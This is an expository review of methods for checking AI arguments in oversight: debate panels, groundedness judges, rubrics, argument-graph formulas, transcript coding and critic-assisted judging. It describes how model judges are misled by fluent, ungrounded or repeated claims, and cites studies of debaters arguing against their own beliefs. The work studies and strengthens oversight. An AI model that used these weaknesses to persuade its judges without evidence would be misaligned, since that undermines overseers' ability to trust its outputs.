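Having several checkers discuss a claim might help when one alone is unreliable. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) tested a panel of three GPT-5.5 agents on 1,950 examples from six datasets. A sceptic looked for contradictions and missing support, an advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. Each agent read the same claim and evidence, gave a verdict, then read the others' arguments and gave a second verdict. Fixed rules combined the final verdicts,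 usually by majority. Ji calls this a debate, although the agents did not have to defend opposing answers.

| Dataset | Single model | Panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (subtly edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed (sets of four claims) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved text) | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
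| WiCE (claims from Wikipedia) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact were statistically reliable. However, these differences do not measure the effect of discussion. The single model was GPT-5 mini, so any gain may have come from using GPT-5.5 instead. When Ji compared the panel with a different reference model, the 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a 1.3-point loss. A fair test would compare the panel with a single GPT-5.5 judge.

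The evidence from within the panel does not have this problem, and it gives little reason to expect much from discussion. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from the first-round arguments. The median was 0.068, where 0 means nothing new. The agents could point out details that others had overlooked but could not supply a source that none of them had.

The judges' confidence was no better a guide to whether their verdicts were right. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

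Rewriting the agents' instructions also had limited success. Ji tried seven alternatives on 120 new examples. The best raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, mainly because the panel answered in cases where it had previously abstained. That gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of alternatives. The panel got 49 examples wrong under every version, and in 40 of them it rejected a supported claim.

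### Why long arguments are harder

The Composed dataset shows how over-rejection can grow with the length of an argument. Ji joined four WiCE claims into one and counted the result as supported only if the evidence supported all four. If a judge checks each claim independently with 90% accuracy, the chance of getting all four right is

0.9⁴ = 65.6%

Suppose a judge checks each claim with 90% accuracy and the errors are independent. If the judge rejects an argument whenever one claim fails, they would reject about a third of fully supported arguments with four claims. A fully supported argument with 20 claims would have only a 12% chance of passing.

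The panel did much worse. It recognised only 3.8% of the fully supported sets, and the single model recognised 0.2%. Yet the panel had recognised 79.5% of supported WiCE claims when it judged them one at a time. If it had judged the four claims in each set independently at that rate, it would have recognised about 40% of the supported sets. Its overall accuracy was still 50.5%, but half the sets were unsupported, so a judge who rejected everything would score 50%.

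Ji did not test whether checking the four claims separately would have solved the problem. Separate checks would at least show which claim had failed, so the judge could recheck it. The last step of the procedure also helps, because a failed claim should count against the conclusion only if the conclusion depends on it.

### Scoring a whole argument at once

Many model judges skip the individual claims and give the whole argument a single groundedness score. Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025), in *ConQRet*, tested such judges on arguments about controversial questions from the website ProCon.org, together with the web pages the arguments cited. They had GPT-4o replace 5 or 20 sentences with ones that contradicted the sources. An average argument had 32 sentences. They then compared several ways of asking a model for a groundedness score, including these three:

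| Instructions to the judge | No false sentences | 5 false sentences | 20 false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score groundedness directly | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Apply a fixed set of criteria | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Rate each document, then groundedness and 15 other qualities | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The scores fell as the number of false sentences rose, so they are somewhat informative. But with the third set of instructions, the score was still 0.73 when well over half of an average argument contradicted its sources. An overseer therefore needs to test the exact instructions on arguments with known errors before choosing a passing score. Dhole and colleagues conclude that prompted judges do not reliably evaluate groundedness and struggle most with small differences in the amount of false content.

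Breaking the task into parts did help the judge recognise irrelevant documents. When the researchers replaced 50% of the documents with irrelevant ones instead of 20%, the true proportion of relevant documents fell from 0.25 to 0.10. A direct relevance score rose from 0.82 to 0.91, while the score based on rating each document fell from 0.35 to 0.17. The instructions that broke the task into parts still asked for only one groundedness score for the whole argument, which may be why they worked so badly on false sentences.

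The planted sentences were also a fairly easy test, because they contradicted the sources. In Google's summaries, claims that no source addressed were more than twice as common as contradicted ones. To find an unaddressed claim, a judge has to check that none of the documents supports it.

### Giving experts something to check

Expertise alone does not make claim-checking reliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among them, with four planted errors for every supported claim. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Given that ratio, they must have missed between about a quarter and a half of the errors.

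The specialists then acted as auditors. When an AI agent disagreed with an existing verdict, it had to propose a new one with evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The agents became more capable from round to round, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Still, assessing a specific objection is easier than searching a long report for errors, and a critic or an opposing debater gives the judge specific objections to assess.

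Huang and colleagues also warn against checking claims only against the sources an argument cites, because those sources may be outdated, disputed or selectively chosen. Even if someone added air measurements to the bus-lane file and the file then supported every stated claim, the judge would still have to look elsewhere to learn of the similar fall in nearby cities.

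## Scoring arguments with rubrics and argument graphs

After checking claims one at a time, the judge still has to decide how good the whole argument is. With a rubric, the judge scores several qualities of the argument separately. With an argument graph, the judge records which claims support or attack which others, and a formula turns those links into a score for the conclusion.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

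In rubric scoring, a model judge rates an argument's evidence, reasoning, relevance and clarity separately, usually on a short scale. The table gives invented scores from 1 to 3 for the bus-lane argument and for a rambling reply that the lane made little difference, which includes the published admissions figures from nearby cities.

| Quality | Question for the judge | Bus-lane argument | Rambling reply |
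|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Does the evidence support the claims the conclusion depends on? | 1 | 3 |
| Reasoning | Would the conclusion follow if the claims were true? | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance | Do the claims bear on the conclusion? | 3 | 2 |
| Clarity | Is the argument easy to follow? | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 9 | 9 |

An overseer who saw only the totals would think the two arguments equally good. A judge who gives one overall grade can also let clarity make up for weak evidence without anyone noticing. One remedy is to set a minimum score for evidence, so that an argument with a 1 for evidence fails whatever its total.

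Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, use a rubric with a rule of this kind. A model judge scores each debater from 1 to 3 on following instructions, justifying claims and grounding them in evidence. It also raises a flag for a critical failure, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction. The final score is

*Q* = 0 if the judge raises the flag, and otherwise *Q* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃

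where *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are the three scores. A debater who invents a source therefore gets 0 even if the rest of the speech is excellent.

The bus-lane argument would probably still score well on this rubric. It contains no invented evidence or contradiction, so the judge would have no reason to raise the flag. The evidence score depends on whether an argument refers to concrete, specific information, and the speaker gives a date and an exact percentage. To catch the gap, the rubric has to cover the evidence for the claims the conclusion depends on, as the table does.

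It is also safer to ask for the evidence score in a separate request, with the sources attached, because a judge who rates everything at once may let a clear style raise the other scores. Dhole and colleagues got their least sensitive groundedness scores when they asked for all the ratings at once.

### What an overall grade measures

In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested how closely models' overall grades for debate speeches match people's. They used 631 speeches, averaging about 600 words, on 76 topics. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated systems produced the rest. For each speech, 15 people had rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers asked 23 models the same question.

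Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly, while several larger ones did about as well as a human rater. Qwen-2.5-72B agreed with individual people more closely than those people agreed with each other. Asking models to explain their grades slightly improved most of the larger ones and made some of the smaller ones worse.

The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but graded them lower, especially the machine-written ones. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, only about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, and that averaging 15 people's ratings smooths out extremes. Averaging would narrow the spread of grades for individual speeches, but it wouldn't by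 itself explain why several models graded the same group of speeches lower than people did. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't use the same pass mark for a model as for human raters.

The GPT-2 grades also show how hard it is to interpret a single score. Sternlicht and colleagues note that these speeches may flow well but have weak arguments. On average, people rated them above the midpoint of the scale, which could mean that the raters rewarded the flow or that they graded all speeches generously. Separate scores for reasoning and clarity would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

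The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, two for each topic. The five strongest judges all rated them above the human experts' speeches. Self-preference can't fully explain this, because two of the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B, come from other companies. No people rated the new speeches, so it is unclear whether human raters would have agreed.

Sternlicht and colleagues summarised Llama-3.3-70B's explanations for its grades. The explanations often cited strong arguments and a coherent opening, and mentioned the use of evidence less often. They described GPT-4.1's speeches as the clearest and most coherent. The model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the task did not require it to check facts. A high grade on this benchmark therefore means that a speech makes a good impression, so the bus-lane argument might earn one.

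### Can a model's own confidence reveal weak evidence?

If scoring the text alone is unreliable, a signal from inside the model that wrote it might help. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. Keramati and colleagues tested whether arguments written with high or steady token probabilities also got better rubric scores.

The debates were about student essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, the Constructor, argued that an essay met a marking criterion, and another, the Auditor, looked for weaknesses in that argument. GPT-5-mini scored both sides' arguments with the rubric. The table gives the rank correlation between token probabilities and rubric scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both rank the arguments in the same order.

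| Rubric score | Constructor | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.384 | 0.170 |
| Justifying claims | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Grounding in evidence | 0.289 | 0.103 |
| Combined score | 0.350 | 0.202 |

All the correlations are positive but weak. Token probabilities account for only about 1% of the variation in ranks for the Auditor's evidence. This matters for oversight because the judge relies on the critical debater to point out missing evidence.

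Token probabilities were better at identifying critical failures. Given one flagged and one unflagged response, they identified the flagged one about 80% of the time for the Constructor and 63% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the best for each score. A companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), gives the results for the two sets of essays separately. For the supportive debater, the best predictor of the combined score was the median probability over the whole response in one set and the range of probabilities over the first three tokens in the other. An overseer who chose a measure using one set might find it worked less well on the other.

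The first three tokens also come before the debater has presented any evidence, so they can't show whether a later claim has support, though they may reveal something about how the model approached the task. The results so far cover only essay scoring, with one model writing and one judging. Keramati and colleagues plan to test whether either signal predicts correct answers in mathematics and factual questions.

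### Better ratings for arguments the model disagreed with

A rubric can also favour a different argument from the one that wins the debate. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran experiments on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first established what each of four models believed by asking each question five times, taking the most common answer, and then rewording the question. They kept only the 145 questions that every model answered consistently.

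The models then debated both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. GPT-5-chat then compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without being told which was which. For all four models, it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and give more examples.

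Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far it applies to AI systems. Part of the conflict may also just be a disagreement between two judges, since one model picked the winners and another rated the arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have shared many of the debaters' beliefs. In simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, whoever was arguing. If the debaters usually believed that side too, they would have won more often when defending their beliefs, even if their arguments were no better.

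The experiment shows that a model can earn a better rating when it argues against its own position than when it argues for it. It can't show that rubrics favour false conclusions, because the questions had no agreed answers. The higher score for evidence is particularly weak reassurance that the arguments were well grounded. The debaters had no source text, so an argument could score well by citing more facts and examples, whether or not they were accurate.

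### Claims as nodes, support and attack as links

A rubric treats an argument as a single block of text. In a debate, though, the value of a claim depends on what the other side says about it and whether anyone answers them. An argument graph represents these relationships with a node for each claim and a link wherever one claim supports or attacks another.

In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each claim starts with a base score from 0 to 1, which represents its strength before its links are considered. A rule then adjusts the score for the claim's supporters and attackers. The default rule is DF-QuAD, which has two steps.

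The first step combines the attackers into one number and the supporters into another. If the attackers have strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, their combined strength is

*a* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…

The same formula gives the combined strength of the supporters, *s*. Each extra attacker raises the attackers' total, but the total never exceeds 1. For example, two attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

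The second step adjusts the base score *b*:

- If *a* is at least as large as *s*, the claim's strength is *b* − *b*(*a* − *s*).
- If *s* is larger, the claim's strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*).

If the attacks on a claim outweigh its support, the claim loses a fraction of its base score equal to the surplus. If the support outweighs the attacks, the score rises by that fraction of the distance between the base score and 1. In a graph without loops, the calculation starts with the claims that nothing supports or attacks and works towards the conclusion.

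Suppose a judge gives the bus-lane conclusion a base score of 0.8, and its support has a strength of 0.3. With no attacks, the conclusion scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. An opponent then points to the similar fall in nearby cities, and the judge scores this attack at 0.9. The attack exceeds the support by 0.6, so the conclusion drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32.

The speaker replies that every city is unique and that serious researchers know better than to compare them. This sounds authoritative but gives no reason why these cities differ in any way that matters. If the judge is impressed and scores the rebuttal at 0.8, the attack falls to 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18. The support is now stronger than the attack, and the conclusion returns to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.82.

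The arithmetic in that calculation is correct, but the result is wrong because the judge overrated the rebuttal. If a judge sets base scores by how convincing each claim sounds, the formula carries the mistake into the conclusion's score, and the two decimal places make that score look more reliable than it is. Base scores for factual claims should come from groundedness checks instead.

The conclusion's base score also needs to be chosen carefully. The 0.8, set before any evidence is counted, may already reflect how persuasive the speech was. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the three results would be 0.65, 0.20 and 0.56.

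### Missing premises and repeated points

Two features of DF-QuAD favour weakly grounded arguments even when the base scores are reasonable. The first is that a claim isn't penalised for lacking support. If the bus-lane speaker offered no reasons and nobody objected, the conclusion would keep its base score of 0.8. Support can only raise a score under this rule, but the speaker's causal explanation fails unless the lane actually cut fumes.

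The judge can deal with this by adding the lack of any evidence in the file that the lane cut fumes to the graph as an attack. If that attack scores 0.9, it keeps the conclusion at about 0.31 even when the empty rebuttal has almost cancelled the point about nearby cities. But someone has to notice that the evidence is missing before they can add the attack.

The other feature is that repetition counts as extra support. Suppose the speaker makes the same supporting point, with a strength of 0.3, in three different ways. If the judge enters all three, their combined strength is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The conclusion would then score 0.61 instead of 0.32 against the nearby-cities attack alone, although the speaker has added no evidence.

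Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by filtering out near-duplicates. Their software converts each claim into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares the lists. It drops a new claim that is too similar to the claims one level up in the graph or to others attached to the same claim. The filter would catch a simple paraphrase but might miss differently worded claims that rest on the same source, so the judge should also check where each supporting claim comes from.

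### Do judges agree more when they score pairs?

Instead of building a graph, a judge could read the whole debate and rank the arguments directly. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) found in *GRASP* that models often disagree when they do this. The researchers generated 7,000 arguments on 50 debate topics, some written independently and others in ten-turn debates. Six models then ranked the arguments within each topic or debate.

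For comparison, the same models scored pairs of arguments from 0 to 1 on how strongly one attacked the other. A fixed formula, also called GRASP, turned those scores into a ranking. The table gives Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Method | Independent arguments | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Rank all the arguments at once | 0.337 | 0.309 |
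| Rank all at once, with a definition of a strong argument | 0.393 | 0.064 |
| Score pairs, then apply the formula | 0.623 | 0.626 |

When models ranked everything at once, any two of them ordered about a third of the pairs differently, compared with about 19% when they used the formula. In a debate about police searches, models that ranked the arguments directly placed one argument for requiring warrants anywhere from 5th to 20th. With the formula, it came first for five of the models and second for the sixth. Giving models a definition of what to look for didn't produce similar agreement, and in debates it made them disagree much more.

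The formula for the strength of argument *j* is

*s*ⱼ = (1 + *β* × defence) / (1 + *α* × attack)

Attack is the sum of the attacks on *j*, each multiplied by the attacker's strength. Defence is a similar sum for arguments that attack *j*'s attackers. The constants *α* and *β* set how much attack and defence matter, and the main experiments used *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.6. Arguments in a debate often attack each other, so their strengths can depend on one another. The software therefore starts every argument at a strength of 1 and repeats the calculation until the strengths settle.

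Misra and colleagues call the result structural sufficiency, meaning how well an argument withstands the attacks actually made against it. They stress that it doesn't measure truth or persuasiveness, and they found it was only weakly related to people's ratings of how convincing arguments were.

The bus-lane example shows how far the two can diverge, even when reduced to the conclusion, the nearby-cities attack at 0.9 and the empty rebuttal at 0.8. Nobody has attacked the rebuttal, so it keeps a strength of 1. The nearby-cities point drops to 1/1.8, or 0.56, and the conclusion scores 0.95. This ranks the rebuttal first, though it is the emptiest statement in the debate, and puts the best-supported statement last. The formula has no base scores, so it can't take into account that the rebuttal lacks evidence.

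The higher agreement among the six models may also reflect mainly which arguments draw the most opposition. The rankings were almost the reverse of an ordering by total attack received, with a correlation of about −0.96. A sound argument that many opponents attack badly could therefore rank below a poor one that nobody attacks.

The pairwise scores are only a rough guide to which argument answers which. Misra and colleagues tested them on 152 points from a debating website, each with a human-written counterpoint. Models gave the intended counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for the other statements on the page. But the intended counterpoint scored highest in only 23% of cases and was among the top five in 67%. Scoring every pair is also slow, since a debate with 20 arguments needs 380 scores and one with 40 needs 1,560.

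### Do graphs lead to better answers?

Whether judges are right matters more than whether they agree, and Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA on questions with known answers. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini act as experts and each propose an answer, then add arguments for and against the proposals. Another model, the orchestrator, sets the base scores. The software builds a graph for each proposed answer, applies DF-QuAD and picks the answer with the highest final strength.

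The table compares this with the best of four simpler methods, in which the same model was given one of two prompts and either answered once or took a majority vote over three attempts. The last column shows results with a correction step.

| Questions | Number | Best simpler method | Graph | Graph with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 500 | 61.8% | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 81.6% |
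| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 45.5% |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The only large gain was on TruthfulQA, where the graph got 28 more questions right. The other differences are small, and the simpler methods did better in two of them. ARGORA also does more work than three separate attempts, because the experts write extra arguments and the orchestrator scores them. Some of the gain may come from this extra work rather than from the rule that combines the scores.

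A more direct test of the graph compares the answer with the highest base score to the answer that wins after DF-QuAD accounts for support and attack. On six of the seven sets, the graph changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse, so the links seem to improve on the orchestrator's initial scores. On team allocation, however, the strongest wrong answer scored higher on average than the strongest right one, so a high final score did not indicate a correct answer.

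Jin and colleagues also describe a case in which the discussion revealed that evidence was missing. They gave ARGORA, this time with a different model as the experts, a fabricated report of a ransomware attack. The experts identified several problems, including the absence of the technical traces a real attack would leave, and concluded that the report was fake. The same model working alone judged it real, as did two larger models. However, the test used only one fabricated report, so a system that labeled every report fake would also have passed.

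In the correction step, the orchestrator also rates each proposed answer after reading the answers and a summary of the discussion, without the graph or its scores. If it prefers a different answer from the graph's top-scoring one by a large enough margin, the software looks for one link whose removal would give that answer the top score in the graph. The software removes the link only if the better match outweighs the disturbance to the other scores.

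Across all 2,454 questions, this added a net two correct answers. That isn't surprising, since the second opinion comes from the same model that set the base scores and uses the same discussion. It also reintroduces an overall verdict, which a fluent but empty argument can influence. A correction based on new evidence, such as the air measurements, would be more useful.

### Finding the score that matters most

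Removing links has a better use, which is to find out which claims the result depends on. Jin and colleagues delete the link from one claim, recalculate the conclusion and record the difference. In the bus-lane graph with the empty rebuttal scored at 0.8, the conclusion stands at 0.82, and the deletions give these results:

| Claim removed | Conclusion without it | Claim's effect on the conclusion |
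|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal about comparing cities | 0.32 | +0.50 |
| Support for the conclusion | 0.66 | +0.17 |
| Nearby-cities attack | 0.86 | −0.04 |

The rebuttal matters far more than anything else, so the judge should check it first. The judge might lower the rebuttal's score from 0.8 to 0.1 after finding no evidence that the nearby cities are a poor comparison. The score for the attack based on nearby cities then rises back to 0.81, and the conclusion's score falls to 0.39.

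Deleting links never changes the conclusion's own base score, so the judge should also test that score by trying lower values. Deletion can't reveal a claim that nobody has entered, either. For example, the missing fume measurements would not appear in the table until someone added their absence as an attack.

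## Reading transcripts to see whether the judge checked the argument

Two judges may both reject the bus-lane argument, one after searching the file for fume measurements and the other because the opponent sounded confident. The first judge is more likely to get the next case right, but an overseer can tell the two apart only by reading the transcript, meaning the speeches and the judge's written reasoning.

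A judge's verdict can also leave out a conflict in the evidence that the judge is able to recognise. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu (2026) gave four model judges 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", but 21% to 48% of the time, depending on the judge, they ruled that the evidence supported or refuted the claim. Xu then asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence was two-sided. The two judges whose answers passed Xu's validity checks recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had given a one-sided verdict.

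### Coding what the judge did

To code a transcript is to give each relevant passage a label from a fixed list. The coder first writes down the claims that the conclusion depends on, then looks for what the judge did with each one. For the claim that the lane cut fumes, the labels could work like this:

| Label | Rule | Example from a judge's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | The judge does something that could have shown the claim or objection to be wrong | "I looked through the file for air measurements and found none." |
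| Summarised | The judge repeats a claim or objection without checking it | "The opponent says there are no air measurements, which is a serious problem." |
| Ignored | The judge does not deal with the claim | The judge discusses only the opening date and the fall in admissions. |

The second judge in the table is right about the measurements, but would have written the same sentence if the opponent had been lying.

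The sample of transcripts should include both right and wrong verdicts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend reading some transcripts by hand before automating anything, and deliberately oversampling rare cases that matter. The overseer then has to correct for the oversampling when estimating how often judges tested the key claim. Suppose they tested it in 90% of right verdicts and 30% of wrong ones. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the rate is 60%, but if only a tenth of all verdicts are wrong, the true rate is 84%.

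Searching transcripts for phrases is a poor substitute for reading them. When Dubois and colleagues looked for AI agents that had refused a task, a search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals phrased in other ways. A search for "I verified" could miss judges who described their checking differently, and it would also find judges who only claimed to have checked.

Coders should not know which answer was right. Someone who knows that a verdict was wrong will tend to see carelessness in the reasoning behind it. A colleague can hide the right answer and the judge's final verdict before coding starts, although coders will often be able to infer the verdict from the reasoning. Coders still need the evidence file because they have to repeat the check to see whether the judge did it properly.

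It also helps to require a quotation for each label. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 language models respond when a user pushes back, six models coded every transcript and had to support each label with an exact quote. A label counted only if at least three of the six assigned it. Because models can all miss the same thing, three people also independently coded 50 of the transcripts for comparison.

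### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people can't apply the labels consistently, the results depend on who did the coding. Two coders should therefore label the same sample without consulting each other. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance.

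Suppose they code 200 passages, with "summarised" and "ignored" combined into "not tested":

| | Second coder: tested | Second coder: not tested |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: tested | 80 | 20 |
| First coder: not tested | 20 | 80 |

The two coders agreed on 160 of the 200 passages, so *p*ₒ is 0.8. Each coder chose "tested" half the time, so by chance both would choose "tested" for 25% of passages and "not tested" for another 25%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

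The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. Suppose both coders say "tested" for 150 passages, both say "not tested" for 10, and they disagree on the other 40, with each saying "tested" for 20 of them. Each coder has then used "tested" 85% of the time, so chance agreement is 74.5% and kappa is only 0.22. The coders agree that judges usually test claims but mostly disagree about which passages are exceptions.

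Overall kappa can also be good when coders apply one of the labels unreliably. Xu points out that the kappa reported for the fact-checking dataset, 0.619, covers all its labels together, and that no figure was given for "conflicting", one of the rarer labels. The overseer should calculate kappa separately for each label, using the labels the coders gave before they discussed their disagreements.

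### What judges' mistakes revealed in 2023

An early study of judges' mistakes formed part of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where human judges did better with debates than with consultancies. The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that had ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with one or more causes. Besides the debates that ended too soon and the evidence that never came out, they found these problems:

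| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts in consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge misunderstood the question | 17% | 4% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

The percentages imply about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, so a difference of four percentage points is only one case. Even so, judges in debates missed a good argument more often than they were persuaded by a stylish bad one.

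One of the published debates shows how a debater can correct such a lapse. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The honest debater argued that he wanted scapegoats for his own plan, and quoted a line about "a cache of small arms". The judge at first leaned 70% towards the other answer, partly because they wrongly thought the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms. The debater pointed out the quote in the next round, and the judge admitted the mistake and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. By the end, the judge had noticed that the honest debater's evidence came from later in the story and that the other debater had not contested it, and was 99% confident in the right answer. The judge in a consultancy on the same question got it wrong.

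The participants also met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. Their advice to judges of consultancies included asking for the text around a quote and describing to the consultant how the opposite answer might be true. They warned judges not to believe a debater just because the debater responds to them.

The researchers tagged only wrong verdicts, so they could not tell how often judges who got the answer right had also missed an argument. A judge may be inattentive in a third of all debates and still usually answer correctly. A sample therefore needs to include both right and wrong verdicts.

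### Adding a critic to code and logic tasks

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, coded both right and wrong verdicts to find out why a critic helps some model judges and not others. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. An answer counted as right if it passed hidden tests or exactly matched the correct grid.

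A stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. In debate, a copy of the same model acted as the critic and decided whether to agree with the answer, and then the two made two rounds of speeches. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer alone. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem and answer, then judged whether the answer was right. The proposer and critic defended only positions they had chosen.

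The researchers scored judges with macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. For each kind of answer, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer it accepts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts all 100 is 75% accurate, but its F1 is 0.86 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. A judge that accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.78.

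| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Verdicts that accepted a wrong answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
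| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two changes are not. In the three pairs where debate helped, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Counting all verdicts makes the improvement look smaller than it was. Only about a quarter of the larger Qwen model's answers were wrong, so its judge went from accepting roughly 60% of the wrong answers to about a third.

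On the logic puzzles, the judge, Opus 4.5, rejected far fewer right answers when it saw the proposer's defence than when it saw the answer alone (down from 21.0% to 2.5% of all verdicts), but it accepted more wrong ones (up from 16.0% to 27.7%). The defence seems to have helped the judge follow right and wrong answers alike. Adding the critic reversed most of the increase in wrong acceptances without bringing back the wrong rejections.

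The first Qwen result depends partly on the judge's instructions to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct its own check. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but barely changed in debate. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which they treat as the safer estimate. They did not repeat this test on the logic puzzles.

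### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helped when two conditions held. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The larger Qwen model's judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer, while the critic's own decisions to agree or disagree imply a score of about 0.86. When the judge also saw the critic's opening, it scored 0.85. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, or only slightly better, so it could add little to the judge's own assessment.

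Results with a stronger judge support this explanation. Replacing the Qwen judge with the same model as the critic reduced debate's gain over consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate.

In all five pairs, the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them. Debate still had no effect in two of those pairs, so this advantage wasn't enough to make debate work.

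The other condition concerns how the judge treats criticism. It must treat an objection as a claim to verify, and not as testimony to weigh or repeat. The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and answer a questionnaire about each one, including whether the judge had done its own derivation and whether it had relied on the debaters' statements. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own:

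| Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The rate was lower in debate than in consultancy, by 51 points for gpt-oss-20B and 14 for Qwen3-4B. It was lower still when the judge saw only the critic's opening speech. The critic's presence apparently led these two judges to do less work themselves.

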